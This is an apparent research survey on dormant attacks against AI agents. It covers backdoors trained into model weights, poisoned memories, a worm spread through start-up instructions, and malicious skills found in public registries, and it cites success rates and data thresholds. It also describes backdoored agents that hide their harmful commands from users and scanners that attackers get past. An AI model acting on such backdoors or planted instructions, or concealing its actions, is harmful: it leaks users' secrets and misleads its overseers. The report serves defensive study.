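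Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were designed to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to install this behaviour, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. One possible reason larger models did not need more poisoned documents is that they learn more from each example, which would offset the greater amount of clean text.

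Gibberish is only a nuisance, and the researchers chose it mainly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. In smaller experiments, they also taught a model to switch from English to German, and used poisoned fine-tuning data to make models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In the fine-tuning experiments, this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

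The figure of 250 is not an estimate of how many web pages it would take to turn a commercial agent against its users. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that a commercial model receives afterwards, and in the language-switching experiment further clean training slowly weakened the behaviour. They also did not try to plant an action, such as stealing a file, which may take more examples to teach.

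### From harmful text to harmful actions

An attacker can also train an agent's model to take a harmful action when triggered. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies to do this. More recent studies have focused on theft. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack that sends out a user's personal details. The agents in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) start stealing credentials once a certain year arrives. The agent in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) takes its harmful action as soon as it has a shell, a tool for running typed commands on a computer.

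| Study | Parameters | Trigger | Acted when triggered | Acted without the trigger | What the test agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 6, 7 and 13 billion | A cue in the user's request, a web page or a shop listing | 85–100% | 0% | Run shell commands, click on web pages or buy goods, depending on the task |
| Zhang and Pei | 7, 12 and 20 billion | Ordinary topic words in a user's question | 94–99% | At most 0.3% with two or more words; up to 1.2% with one | Read stored user details and send web requests |
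| Pallakonda and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | The year given to the agent | At least 99.6% | At most 0.6% | Run shell commands |
| Haryati and Zychlinski | 8 billion | A shell tool on offer at the start of a conversation | As planted in 45 of 45 test conditions | Never, when no shell was on offer | Run shell commands in a container holding a fake secret |

The percentages are not directly comparable because each team wrote its own test. None of the data thefts involved real victims. Zhang and Pei used invented user profiles, and the destination in the SilentCall experiments did not exist.

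BadAgent showed that an attacker can trigger a backdoor without talking to the agent. In the shopping experiment, the trigger was a product on the website, and the agent bought it when it saw the listing. Half of the fine-tuning examples in the main experiments were poisoned, a much larger share than an outsider could realistically get into a developer's data, so the realistic attacker is whoever supplies the model. Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data, but its success rate stayed at 90% or more. Zhan and colleagues later saw the success rate fall much further. The amount of clean data may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues probably used no more than a few hundred clean examples.

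With Back-Reveal, the victims set off the behaviour themselves, because its triggers are combinations of words that a particular group would naturally use, such as livestreamers, AI students or people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease. Whoever publishes the model can therefore choose victims by subject and wait for them to ask a question. The agent then looks up what it has stored about the user, sends it out in a request that resembles a search, and answers the question. On a standard test of conversation, the altered models scored less than 1% below the originals.

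For Back-Reveal, Zhang and Pei measured false activations on 5,000 general questions, and the rate might be higher among questions from the target field that use only some of the trigger words. They also estimated that an attacker could learn nearly eight of ten personal details in five turns of conversation, with replies from the attacker's server steering the user towards revealing more. That estimate assumes the user cooperates throughout. It fell to less than one detail when the conversation had only a one in four chance of continuing as the attacker needed at each turn.

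SilentCall works more like the logic bombs of older software. Its trigger is the date, so nobody has to send anything after the model's release, and every copy that learns the date from its harness would start to misbehave in the same year. In 95% to 97% of cases, the agent issued the harmful command alongside the one the user had asked for. At the standard setting, its replies never mentioned the theft, whereas the unmodified model, shown the same command in its own history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. Pallakonda and colleagues trained the agent on conversations in which the reply left the command out, and it learned to do the same without being rewarded for secrecy. An agent's own account is therefore poor evidence of what it did, although a separate program that checked each command before it ran did catch the harmful one.

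Across 161 training runs with the smaller model, the SilentCall experiments also support Souly and colleagues' finding that whether a backdoor takes hold depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor. Near that threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

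Haryati and Zychlinski, of the software security company JFrog, used the agent's working conditions as the trigger. Their model is harmless in a chat window. In its first exchange with a user after someone connects it to a shell, it tries once to send out a secret, then behaves normally. The behaviour therefore lies dormant between downloading the model and putting it to work. Tests without tools would miss it, but giving the model a shell in an isolated test would trigger it at once.

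The score of 45 out of 45 means that the model showed the planted behaviour in every combination of five formats for requesting tools and nine conditions. In 25 combinations, that behaviour was to send the secret. In the other 20, something the theft needed was missing, such as the network or the secret itself, and the planted behaviour was to fail quietly or do nothing. In 20 separate trials, instructions in the prompt told the model not to run any such routine, and it did so every time. The unmodified model did not attempt the theft in any of 24 tests.

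### What travels with the weights, and what the harness must supply

A weight backdoor spreads through ordinary copying, because the harmful rule is stored in the model's weights. If a company runs one model in a thousand agents, all thousand have the rule. The rule may also survive when people adapt, merge or compress the model and publish the result. Zhan and colleagues give a commercial example of such reuse, though not of a backdoor. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. Anyone in such a chain could also add a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues are particularly concerned about people who compress models to run on ordinary computers, since the compressed copies are widely used.

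Wiping the agent's memory does not help, because the next session loads the same weights. But the weights can do little without the tools and permissions that the harness supplies. Matsuoka lists five things that must all be present for data to leak:

- access to a secret
- the trigger
- the authority to act
- a route out of the system
- someone able to receive or decode what comes out

The theft fails if any one of these is missing. In the JFrog experiment, one basic network service was enough to leak the secret, even though the container blocked all other traffic. When the researchers restricted that service to approved destinations, the secret could no longer get out.

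A model without tools can still do damage, because people act on the text it writes. The first Sleeper Agents models had no tools to call on, but a programmer could copy their insecure code into a product. Text can also carry a hidden message. Matsuoka describes the TrojanStego experiment, in which researchers trained models to conceal a 32-bit secret in ordinary prose, and a receiver recovered it with 87% accuracy. The secret is only about four characters long, but it would reach the receiver in any report or email that someone sent outside the organisation.

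### From laboratory models to released ones

All the agents in these experiments had 30 billion parameters or fewer, which is small compared with the leading commercial models. It is unclear whether size would help an attacker. Souly and colleagues found that larger models needed no more poisoned documents than smaller ones, but they only tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. The evidence on whether backdoors last longer in larger models is mixed.

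Researchers also planted every one of these behaviours themselves, usually with full control of the fine-tuning. High success rates show that a model can learn such a rule well, but not how many downloadable models contain one. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a planted dormant rule led to destruction across a fleet. All the weight backdoors described in the review come from controlled experiments. SilentCall, *Model-as-a-Trojan* and the work of Zhan and colleagues appeared after that date and are also demonstrations.

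The time and computing power needed are unlikely to have held attackers back, since Haryati and Zychlinski trained their model in about three hours on a single Apple computer. A better explanation may be that attackers have had an easier method. Security companies have found malicious model files on public sites, but as Matsuoka explains, these contained ordinary code that runs when someone loads the file, which is simpler to make and more reliable than a backdoor in the weights. Newer file formats block this method by storing only numbers, but those numbers can still encode a harmful behaviour, so weight backdoors could become relatively more attractive as the formats spread.

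The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence against such backdoors than it seems. A backdoor that nobody has triggered has no victims to report it. After one is triggered, an investigator would find a harmful command in the agent's logs, but a clean model that had read a malicious email could have issued the same command. Unless the investigator kept the exact model and could reproduce the behaviour without the email, they might never suspect the weights.

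## Where else in an agent can a dormant instruction be stored?

The harness stores an agent's persistent state outside the model's weights, mostly as ordinary text. Anyone who adds a sentence to that text may be able to change what the agent does months later, even though the model hasn't changed since its developer tested and released it.

### What an agent writes down and when it reads it back

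Agents store facts about their users, summaries of old conversations, and records of past tasks, which they use as examples when a similar task comes up.

In some systems, the model itself decides what to remember and saves it with a memory tool. In others, a separate program called a memory manager, usually a second model, picks out what to keep from the conversation. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements in *Hidden in Memory*. They point out that a manager may run some time after the conversation, when the agent has already taken in any harmful text.

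Saving text can also hide where it came from. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. If the agent saves this claim as a user preference, it may forward every later invoice to that address, and the saved record may look just like one the user dictated.

The harness reloads some of this text every time. Start-up instructions, which set out the agent's role and working rules, usually go into the context at the beginning of each session, and some assistants add every memory they hold. Larger stores need a search. A common method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects have similar lists. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of the current request and $e(r)$ that of a stored record, the similarity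 between them is

$$
s(x,r)=\frac{e(x)\cdot e(r)}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(r)\rVert}
$$

and the agent loads the $k$ records with the highest scores. When record $r$ contains a harmful instruction, this search becomes part of the trigger. In Matsuoka's conditional policy, $T$ can equal 1 only if $r$ is among those $k$ records. The attacker may not need to send anything at that point, since an ordinary request on the right subject will bring the record back.

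### Planted records of past work

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind of attack, tested it on three agents: one that drove a simulated car, one that answered questions and one that handled health records. The researchers added a few false examples to each agent's store, such as 20 among about 23,000 driving experiences. When a request contained a trigger phrase, the search returned only planted examples an average of 81.2% of the time. After such a search, the agents chose the intended harmful action, such as a sudden stop, 59.4% of the time.

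The intended final effect, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all tests. This rate can be higher than the rate for the action because it also covers tests in which the search returned a mixture of planted and genuine examples. Some of the bad outcomes may have been the agents' own mistakes. Without the trigger, accuracy fell by only 0.74% on average. The attack did not require training the model, but the attacker had to be able to write to the store and get the trigger phrase into a user's request.

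In *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), the attacker only supplied a document. While reading it, the agent, a data-analysis program using OpenAI's GPT-4o, ran code that built a poisoned memory store. The store held 100 genuine records and 10 planted ones. The planted records presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as methods that had worked before.

For 12 ordinary requests, the search returned 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were planted. A random draw would have returned about four planted ones. However, the researchers wrote the requests themselves and measured only retrieval. They argue that an agent imitates the successes it finds in its memory, but they don't report how often this agent did so.

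*MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2026) measured both steps. The researchers placed three planted records among 300 genuine ones and gave the agent tasks in which it could choose a safe tool, such as one that diagnoses a fault, or a risky one, such as one that shuts down the server. The planted records resembled a technical fact, an incident report and a company policy. All three made the risky choice seem reasonable, but none contained an instruction about which tool to use.

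The agents retrieved at least one planted record in 92.3% of tasks on average. Across ten models and three sets of tasks, they chose the risky tool between 50.5% and 85.9% of the time. In these tests, the researchers wrote the records directly to the memory store. When they instead passed the records to the agent in conversation, and the memory software rewrote them before saving, the success rate fell by 9.9% on average.

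A growing memory weakened the attack more, lowering its success rate to 43.1% by the time the store held 2,000 genuine records. This happens because each new record on the same subject may score higher in the search than a planted one and push it out of the top $k$. A planted memory can lose much of its effect this way without anyone finding it. In one set of tests, a second model that audited the store for suspicious entries reduced the success rate from 78.6% to 54.9%. The experiments covered only single choices of tool, and the attacker knew how the memory software worked. In a longer task, a person might notice the bad choice before it did any damage.

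### False memories about the user

Pulipaka and colleagues studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls only content that the user asks the assistant to read, such as a web page or a shared file. Text in that content leads the assistant to save a false fact about the user, for example that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants exported files sent to a certain address. The saved memory has no effect until a later conversation touches on the subject.

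The researchers tested 700 pairs of documents and false memories on six models. In 500 of the pairs, the memory was meant to change what the assistant said, and in the other 200 it was meant to change what an agent did. They measured retrieval and use separately, on a sample of 400 false memories that were already in the store. Otherwise, a model that seldom saved false memories would have given them too few cases to study. The results for agent actions were:

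| Model | Saved with the model's own memory tool | Saved by a separate manager | Retrieved for a related request | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

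The separate manager saved fewer false memories, probably because it received only the user's request and the assistant's reply. The attack had to influence the reply before the manager could save a false memory. When the researchers ran the same conversations through five different managers, the share of false memories saved ranged from 24.3% to 63.8%.

The study's abstract gives 60–89% as the rate at which false memories cause harmful actions. This is the last column of the table, so it applies only after a memory has been both saved and retrieved. (The introduction mistakenly calls it a retrieval rate.) For the whole attack to work, the agent must save the memory ($S$), retrieve it ($R$) and use it ($U$):

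$$
P(S\cap R\cap U)=P(S)\,P(R\mid S)\,P(U\mid S\cap R)
$$

No factor can be greater than 1, so the attack cannot succeed more often than its least likely stage, and it will succeed less often if other stages sometimes fail. For related requests, Pulipaka and colleagues report end-to-end rates of 3.0% to 66.0% for agent actions, depending on the model, and 41.0% to 73.9% for changes in what the assistant said. Multiplying the averages in the table does not give exactly these rates because the averages come from different sets of cases.

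The 3.0% presumably belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.6. It acted on 60% of the false memories it retrieved, but it saved so few that the attack usually failed at the start. GPT-5.4 saved 99.4% of the false memories meant to change its conversation, but only 42% of those it later retrieved affected its answers. A developer who measured only one stage could badly misjudge either model.

When the later request was unrelated to the false memory, the end-to-end rate was at most 5% for actions and 1% for conversation. This is good for the user in the short run, but it also means a tester who asks about other subjects will probably see a normal assistant.

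The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. Because the researchers had picked attacks that already worked, these figures show that real products have the weakness but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

Warning models against saving memories from outside documents helped some much more than others. The best-tuned warning reduced saving to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even when the attack was adapted to the warning. For Kimi K2.6, it cut the saving rate for conversational memories to 6.2%, but the adapted attack raised the rate back to 64.6%.

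### When the agent makes new copies

Yang and colleagues followed planted instructions over a longer period, using 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging, each with 3 to 60 task sessions. They added the harmful text once, to something the agent read in one session, then let the agent continue its ordinary work. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to a particular memory system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

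They also distinguished two ways an instruction can last. The original record may stay in the store, or the agent may retrieve it, act on it and save an account of what it did, which repeats the instruction in new words. In the second case, an operator who deletes the original would leave the newer copies behind. Unlike the footholds in a botnet, which tend to disappear as owners patch and replace their machines, a stored instruction can become more common as the agent does its normal work.

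### AgentWorm: instructions that load at every start

Start-up instructions are a more dependable hiding place than searchable memory, because the agent reads them in every session whatever the user asks. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on these instructions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw agents keep their instructions in plain-language files that they can edit, and the platform loads these files without checking who wrote them. The agents also exchange messages with people and one another.

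The attack was a worm in which an infected agent persuaded another agent to add text to its start-up instructions. The text contained a harmful task and a rule for passing the text on. The researchers ran all the tests on an isolated network and counted a trial as a full success only if the victim saved the text, carried out the task after a restart and then passed the text on while answering an ordinary message.

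They ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of five models, three routes of infection and three harmful tasks. Overall, 63% succeeded in full, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5. Malicious skills were the most effective route, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. An infected agent could make up to three attempts in each trial, and the extra attempts raised the success rate. With DeepSeek V3.2, it rose from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after all three.

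In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted infected agents five times. The text was still in the start-up instructions in all 90. The agents carried out the task again after an average of 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. These trials appear to have used MiniMax M2.5, the most compliant of the five models. Other models might carry out the task less often, but the text would stay in the file unless something removed it.

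The worm could also pass through several agents in a row. In tests that allowed up to five steps, the average chain was 4.8 steps long for skills, 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. Chains of direct messages were shorter because each agent reworded the text slightly and the instructions became vaguer, while skills and web pages carried the same text every time.

An adapted version also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed platform, in 57% of trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. Hermes loads the full text of a skill only when a conversation requires it, so the harmful task stayed inactive until a suitable conversation occurred. The Hermes version is therefore closer to a dormant capability than the OpenClaw version, which acts at the next restart.

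From these results, the researchers projected that the worm could infect most of a population of 40,000 agents. Their model assumes that each agent is in contact with five others in every cycle and that infection succeeds as often as it did in the laboratory. They accept that real spread would be slower, because people might notice the odd requests and busy channels would bury some of them. The projection is best read as an illustration of the model's assumptions.

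### Asymptomatic carriers and the sandbox

The researchers tried two of OpenClaw's existing controls that might stop such an attack, using four of the models. One restricted the commands an agent could run. The other was a sandbox, an isolated container that discards file changes when the session ends.

| What the victim did | No added control | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved the text | 79% | 75% | 0% |
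| Carried out the harmful task | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped only the harmful task, although the two controls look equally good in the last row. Agents edited their start-up instructions through a separate function that the restriction did not cover, so most of them still saved the text and sent it to others. Zhang and colleagues call an agent that spreads the text without carrying out the task an asymptomatic carrier. Some agents became carriers even without the added control. Kimi K2.5, for example, passed the text on in 55% of the main trials but carried out the task in only 48%.

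The harmful task in a carrier is a dormant capability because the agent lacks permission to perform it. An administrator who relaxed the restriction months later, perhaps to let the agent do some useful job, could unknowingly activate the task at the next restart, without any further action by the attacker. In the meantime, the carrier keeps sending the text to other agents, which gives defenders something to look for.

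The sandbox worked because the change never reached the real start-up file, so after a restart the agent had no planted text to follow or pass on. The zeros therefore come from the sandbox's design rather than from a model refusing the request, and they depend on the sandbox having no flaw that lets a program escape. The victims in these trials started out clean, so the result does not show that switching on a sandbox would cure an agent whose instructions were already infected. A sandbox of this kind would presumably discard useful changes along with harmful ones.

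Few operators seem to restrict commands or turn on the sandbox. In April 2026 the researchers collected OpenClaw settings files that people had published on GitHub. Of the 82 they could read, three restricted commands and none turned on the sandbox. Many of these files were templates or backups, so they may not represent working systems well. But none of the 14 files from active deployments used either control.

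Written warnings were a weaker defence. The strictest prohibited the agent from changing its own files at the request of outsiders and reduced full infections from 65% to 37%. When an agent's instructions contained both the warning and the planted text, it tended to treat them as equally authoritative and follow whichever was more specific.

### Stored instructions and weight backdoors compared

| | Weight backdoor | Searchable memory | Start-up instructions |
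|---|---|---|---|
| Placing | Requires influence over training, or a tampered model that someone installs | May take one document that the agent reads | Requires the agent to edit its instructions or install a skill |
| Spread | Goes wherever people copy or adapt the model | Reaches every agent that shares the store | Can pass between agents in messages, or through a shared skill or update |
| Survival | Survives a memory wipe; further training may weaken it | Survives a change of model; new records may crowd it out | Survives restarts and a change of model |
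| Removal | Replace the model | Delete the record and any later copies, or rebuild the store | Restore a clean copy that the agent cannot edit |

Stored instructions are much easier to place than backdoors in a model's weights, but they are less reliable. The attackers in most weight-backdoor experiments controlled the training, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues' attacker needed only a document that the user would open. Trained backdoors usually acted in more than nine out of ten triggered cases. A false memory must first be saved and retrieved, and even then the model may ignore it.

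It is less clear whether a backdoored model or a poisoned memory or start-up instruction would affect more agents. A poisoned memory normally affects one user or organisation, whereas a backdoor in a popular model also reaches companies that have never shared data with each other. But the AgentWorm experiments suggest that start-up instructions can spread between agents that share only a messaging channel.

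People can read stored instructions, which should make them easier to remove, but someone still has to recognise a false record among hundreds of real ones. Deleting the whole store is safer but also destroys what made the agent useful. *MemSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for memory attacks, therefore counts a repair as successful only if it removes or neutralises the harmful content and keeps the genuine memories the user needs. For start-up instructions, Matsuoka recommends restoring a signed copy from somewhere the agent cannot change.

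Replacing the model leaves stored text in place but may change how the agent responds to it. The same worm succeeded about twice as often with MiniMax M2.5 as with Kimi K2.5. An instruction that one model has ignored for months could therefore start to work after a routine switch to another.

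## Have dormant footholds been found in agent software in use?

Researchers planted the backdoors, false memories and worms described so far, mostly on test systems. Since 2025, people have found harmful instructions in agent software that the public was installing. These cases vary in how much they prove. Malicious placement means someone deliberately put harmful code or instructions where others would install them. Persistence means the foothold outlasts the session in which it arrived. Delayed activation is harder to establish, because it requires evidence that the foothold was in place for a time before anyone or anything triggered it.

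### Amazon Q: a destructive instruction that could not run

In July 2025 an intruder got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the company's build system had overly broad permissions. The intruder used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the code passed the Amazon Q agent a prompt asking for commands to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources.

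Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the malicious change to 13 July, its release to 17 July and its discovery by outside security researchers to 23 July. AWS does not say how many people installed the compromised version. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so no customer's systems changed.

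The harmful code remained in every copy of 1.84.0 that users had not updated, and AWS asked them to remove those copies and any versions that other developers had derived from them. But the code could not run, so it was not a dormant capability, and nothing suggests that the intruder meant to activate it later. The case shows that an intruder placed malicious code through a trusted update, as in SolarWinds, but not whether the agent would have followed the prompt.

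Coding agents can also be compromised by package worms, which spread through the shared code packages that programmers install. Matsuoka lists package worms and persistence in agents' stored state among the things already seen in separate real incidents. In May 2026, a package worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud left start-up hooks in the settings of coding agents. The harness runs these commands automatically when the agent starts, and deleting the infected package would not necessarily remove them from the settings. The hooks are evidence of malicious placement and persistence, but they are not by themselves evidence of delayed activation, because they run at every start.

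### How many public skills are malicious?

Most of the known cases involve skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They first searched each skill's scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to catch wording that a plain text search would miss, and found 4,287 candidates.

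The researchers then ran every candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it read, changed and sent. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds. Suspicious behaviour appeared in 762 skills, and two reviewers working separately confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them. The study does not report the number of victims.

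More than half of the 157 skills came from a single actor who imitated well-known brands. Most of the harmful content (84.2% of the flaws) was in the plain-language instruction files, where a scanner built for program code would probably miss it. The skills typically collected credentials or downloaded and ran outside code as soon as someone used them, so they are mainly evidence of malicious placement rather than dormancy. However, 18.4% of the undocumented behaviours the researchers identified were conditional triggers.

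Liu and colleagues also checked a sample of 413 candidates that they had not confirmed as malicious. In 93.2% of these, they found "dormant triggers" that had not fired within the 60 seconds. They did not show that these skills were harmful, and a harmless backup tool that runs at midnight also has a trigger that a one-minute test will miss. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools. The remaining 1.9%, about eight skills, were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that share held for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, the test missed about 80 attacks, half as many as it confirmed. Attacks could also have gone undetected among the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, since the researchers never ran those.

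Other surveys give very different rates. Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* (2026) reports that the security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw agents, and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Of those, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills in seven registries. Manual review confirmed 400 of them.

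The higher rate on ClawHub probably reflects one campaign flooding a small, new marketplace. The number of malicious skills is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills, but it counts a skill again when someone republishes it under a new name. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86.3% asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The study regards most of them as familiar software supply-chain abuse in a new setting.

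Some skills in the early ClawHub campaigns posed as automatic updaters and scheduled a recurring task on the user's machine, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The task kept the attacker's channel open even after the user removed the skill.

### Clean copies that turned malicious

The clearest real case of a delayed attack began in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how someone copied the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a look-alike name on skills.sh, a public registry run by the software company Vercel. On 5 July the skill files were still unchanged copies, and one of them already showed 2,264 installations. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and keys.

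The main skill files described ordinary tasks. An agent would open the harmful guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so someone who tried a skill on another task could have seen nothing wrong. Several of the skills also directed agents to other skills in the group, so a skill without any harmful command could still lead an agent to the guide.

Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August, while running a large batch of skills in test environments for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub, which hosted the files, removed them within 12 hours of being told. By then the registry had counted more than 1.7 million installations across the family of related skills. That total may count the same user repeatedly, and Zenity Labs does not know how many separate victims there were. In its tests, the attacker's server delivered a program that collected credentials, so the foothold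 worked.

The same attacker also put two harmful packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. One was discovered in under two hours and the other within an hour. The harmful skills stayed up for three weeks.

This case shows placement, persistence and delayed activation, but the type of delay depended on when people installed the skill. People who installed a skill before 11 July received a clean copy, which would have become dangerous only if they later updated or reinstalled it. Zenity Labs does not say how many did. The attacker had held back the harmful content so that the listing could build up a reputation first. People who installed after 11 July received a working foothold that would stay inactive until their agent had to set up Paperclip.

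Removing the listing left installed copies in place, and users have to remove them by hand, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. The article also describes another skill from Zenity's research that directed the agent to rewrite its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. AgentWorm altered the same kind of instructions in the laboratory.

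### The Air Security experiment

In the Air Security experiment, the researchers controlled both the installation and the activation. The Hacker News (2026) describes how they made the skill look trustworthy. The skill, called brand-landingpage, supposedly built web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The researchers submitted it to a repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and it then appeared to share the repository's popularity. The researchers aimed the Instagram advertisement at marketers, salespeople and designers.

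The skill relied on an outside page whose address looked like Google's and at first led to the real Stitch documentation. The researchers later replaced that page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to the company, which let the company count the agents it had reached.

The count of about 26,000 therefore refers to agents that ran a harmless script. Air Security says it could have taken full control of them and that some were on corporate accounts. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed these claims and that the company was launching a marketplace for vetted skills at the time. The method is better supported than the number, because other researchers have separately shown that scanners miss content behind external links. The experiment demonstrates persistence and delayed activation on real users' machines,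 but not malicious placement, since the people who placed the skill meant no harm.

A later project by the same company did not require anyone to publish a deceptive skill. *Partnering with Air*, by an investor at Sequoia Capital, says Air found 925 live skills that took code or instructions from dead links. Air registered the abandoned addresses and, by this account, gained control of about 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. The number again comes from an interested party. But if the method works as described, checking a skill author's honesty is not enough, because a stranger can later buy an address that the author let lapse.

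### Why approval at installation says little about later behaviour

A scan at installation examines a skill's files at one moment. Let $f_0$ be those files and $e_0$ the outside pages they refer to at that time. The scanner gives a verdict on the files alone, while at a later time $t$ the agent acts on both files and pages:

$$
\text{verdict}=V(f_0),\qquad \text{behaviour at time } t=B(f_t,e_t)
$$

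The verdict can become outdated if either $f$ or $e$ changes. The Paperclip attacker changed $f$ by adding a file to skills that were already listed. Air Security changed $e$ without changing the skill's files. An organisation can prevent the first kind of change by pinning the version it uses, so that $f_t=f_0$, but this does not prevent the second. Even if neither changes, the agent's memory, permissions and tasks will, and a harmful instruction may take effect only during a particular task.

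Scanners can also find a risky link and misjudge it. Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026), an automated auditor whose reports appear on skills.sh, examined a skill called brand-landingpage on 23 April. Its report mentioned the instruction to install a component from outside documentation, but described the address as the vendor's, called the step "a standard setup procedure" and rated the skill safe. In fact, Air Security controlled the address. The scanner had no good way to tell who owned the page or what it would contain a month later.

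An attacker can also test a skill against the scanners before publishing it. About three weeks before Air Security announced its results, the security company Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by skills.sh. It concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a harmful skill until it passes. Scanners also tend to disagree about what is suspicious. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the skills that any of them flagged.

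Stricter rules would also block useful tools. Among the skills surveyed by Liu and colleagues, blocking every one with a suspicious pattern would have blocked about 26 unconfirmed skills for every one confirmed as malicious. Many of the unconfirmed skills would have good reasons to read passwords or contact a server.

Registry scanning has missed malicious skills. ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and ClawScan after the campaigns of early 2026, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available there between February and May. One contained 22 megabytes of filler, which put it over the size limit of many scanners. JFrog had publicly identified that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that claim to have security checks.

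Scanning is still useful, because many of the known malicious skills come from a few campaigns that reuse the same template, which a scanner can be updated to recognise. But a clean result mostly means that the files did not resemble known attacks on the day of the scan.

### Skills that enrol an agent in an outside network

Some ClawHub skills enrolled the agent in an outside task network that could send it jobs. This gave outsiders a standing channel to the agent without conventional malware. Whether this is an attack is disputed. Companies often install software that checks a server for work, and a user might knowingly lend an agent to such a network.

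*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) takes the stricter view, in which concealment matters as much as the command channel. It classifies 82 hidden malicious skills, all of which combined an innocent-looking description with a concealed purpose. The attackers' goals it lists include stealing credentials and registering the agent with an outside command server.

Two of the skills that Unit 42 reported show how an outsider might use such a channel. The first, letssendit, directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, in a coordinated scheme that Unit 42 calls fraud. The operator could buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. The second, money-radar, offered financial advice. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of products from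 the publisher's website and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without updating the installed skill.

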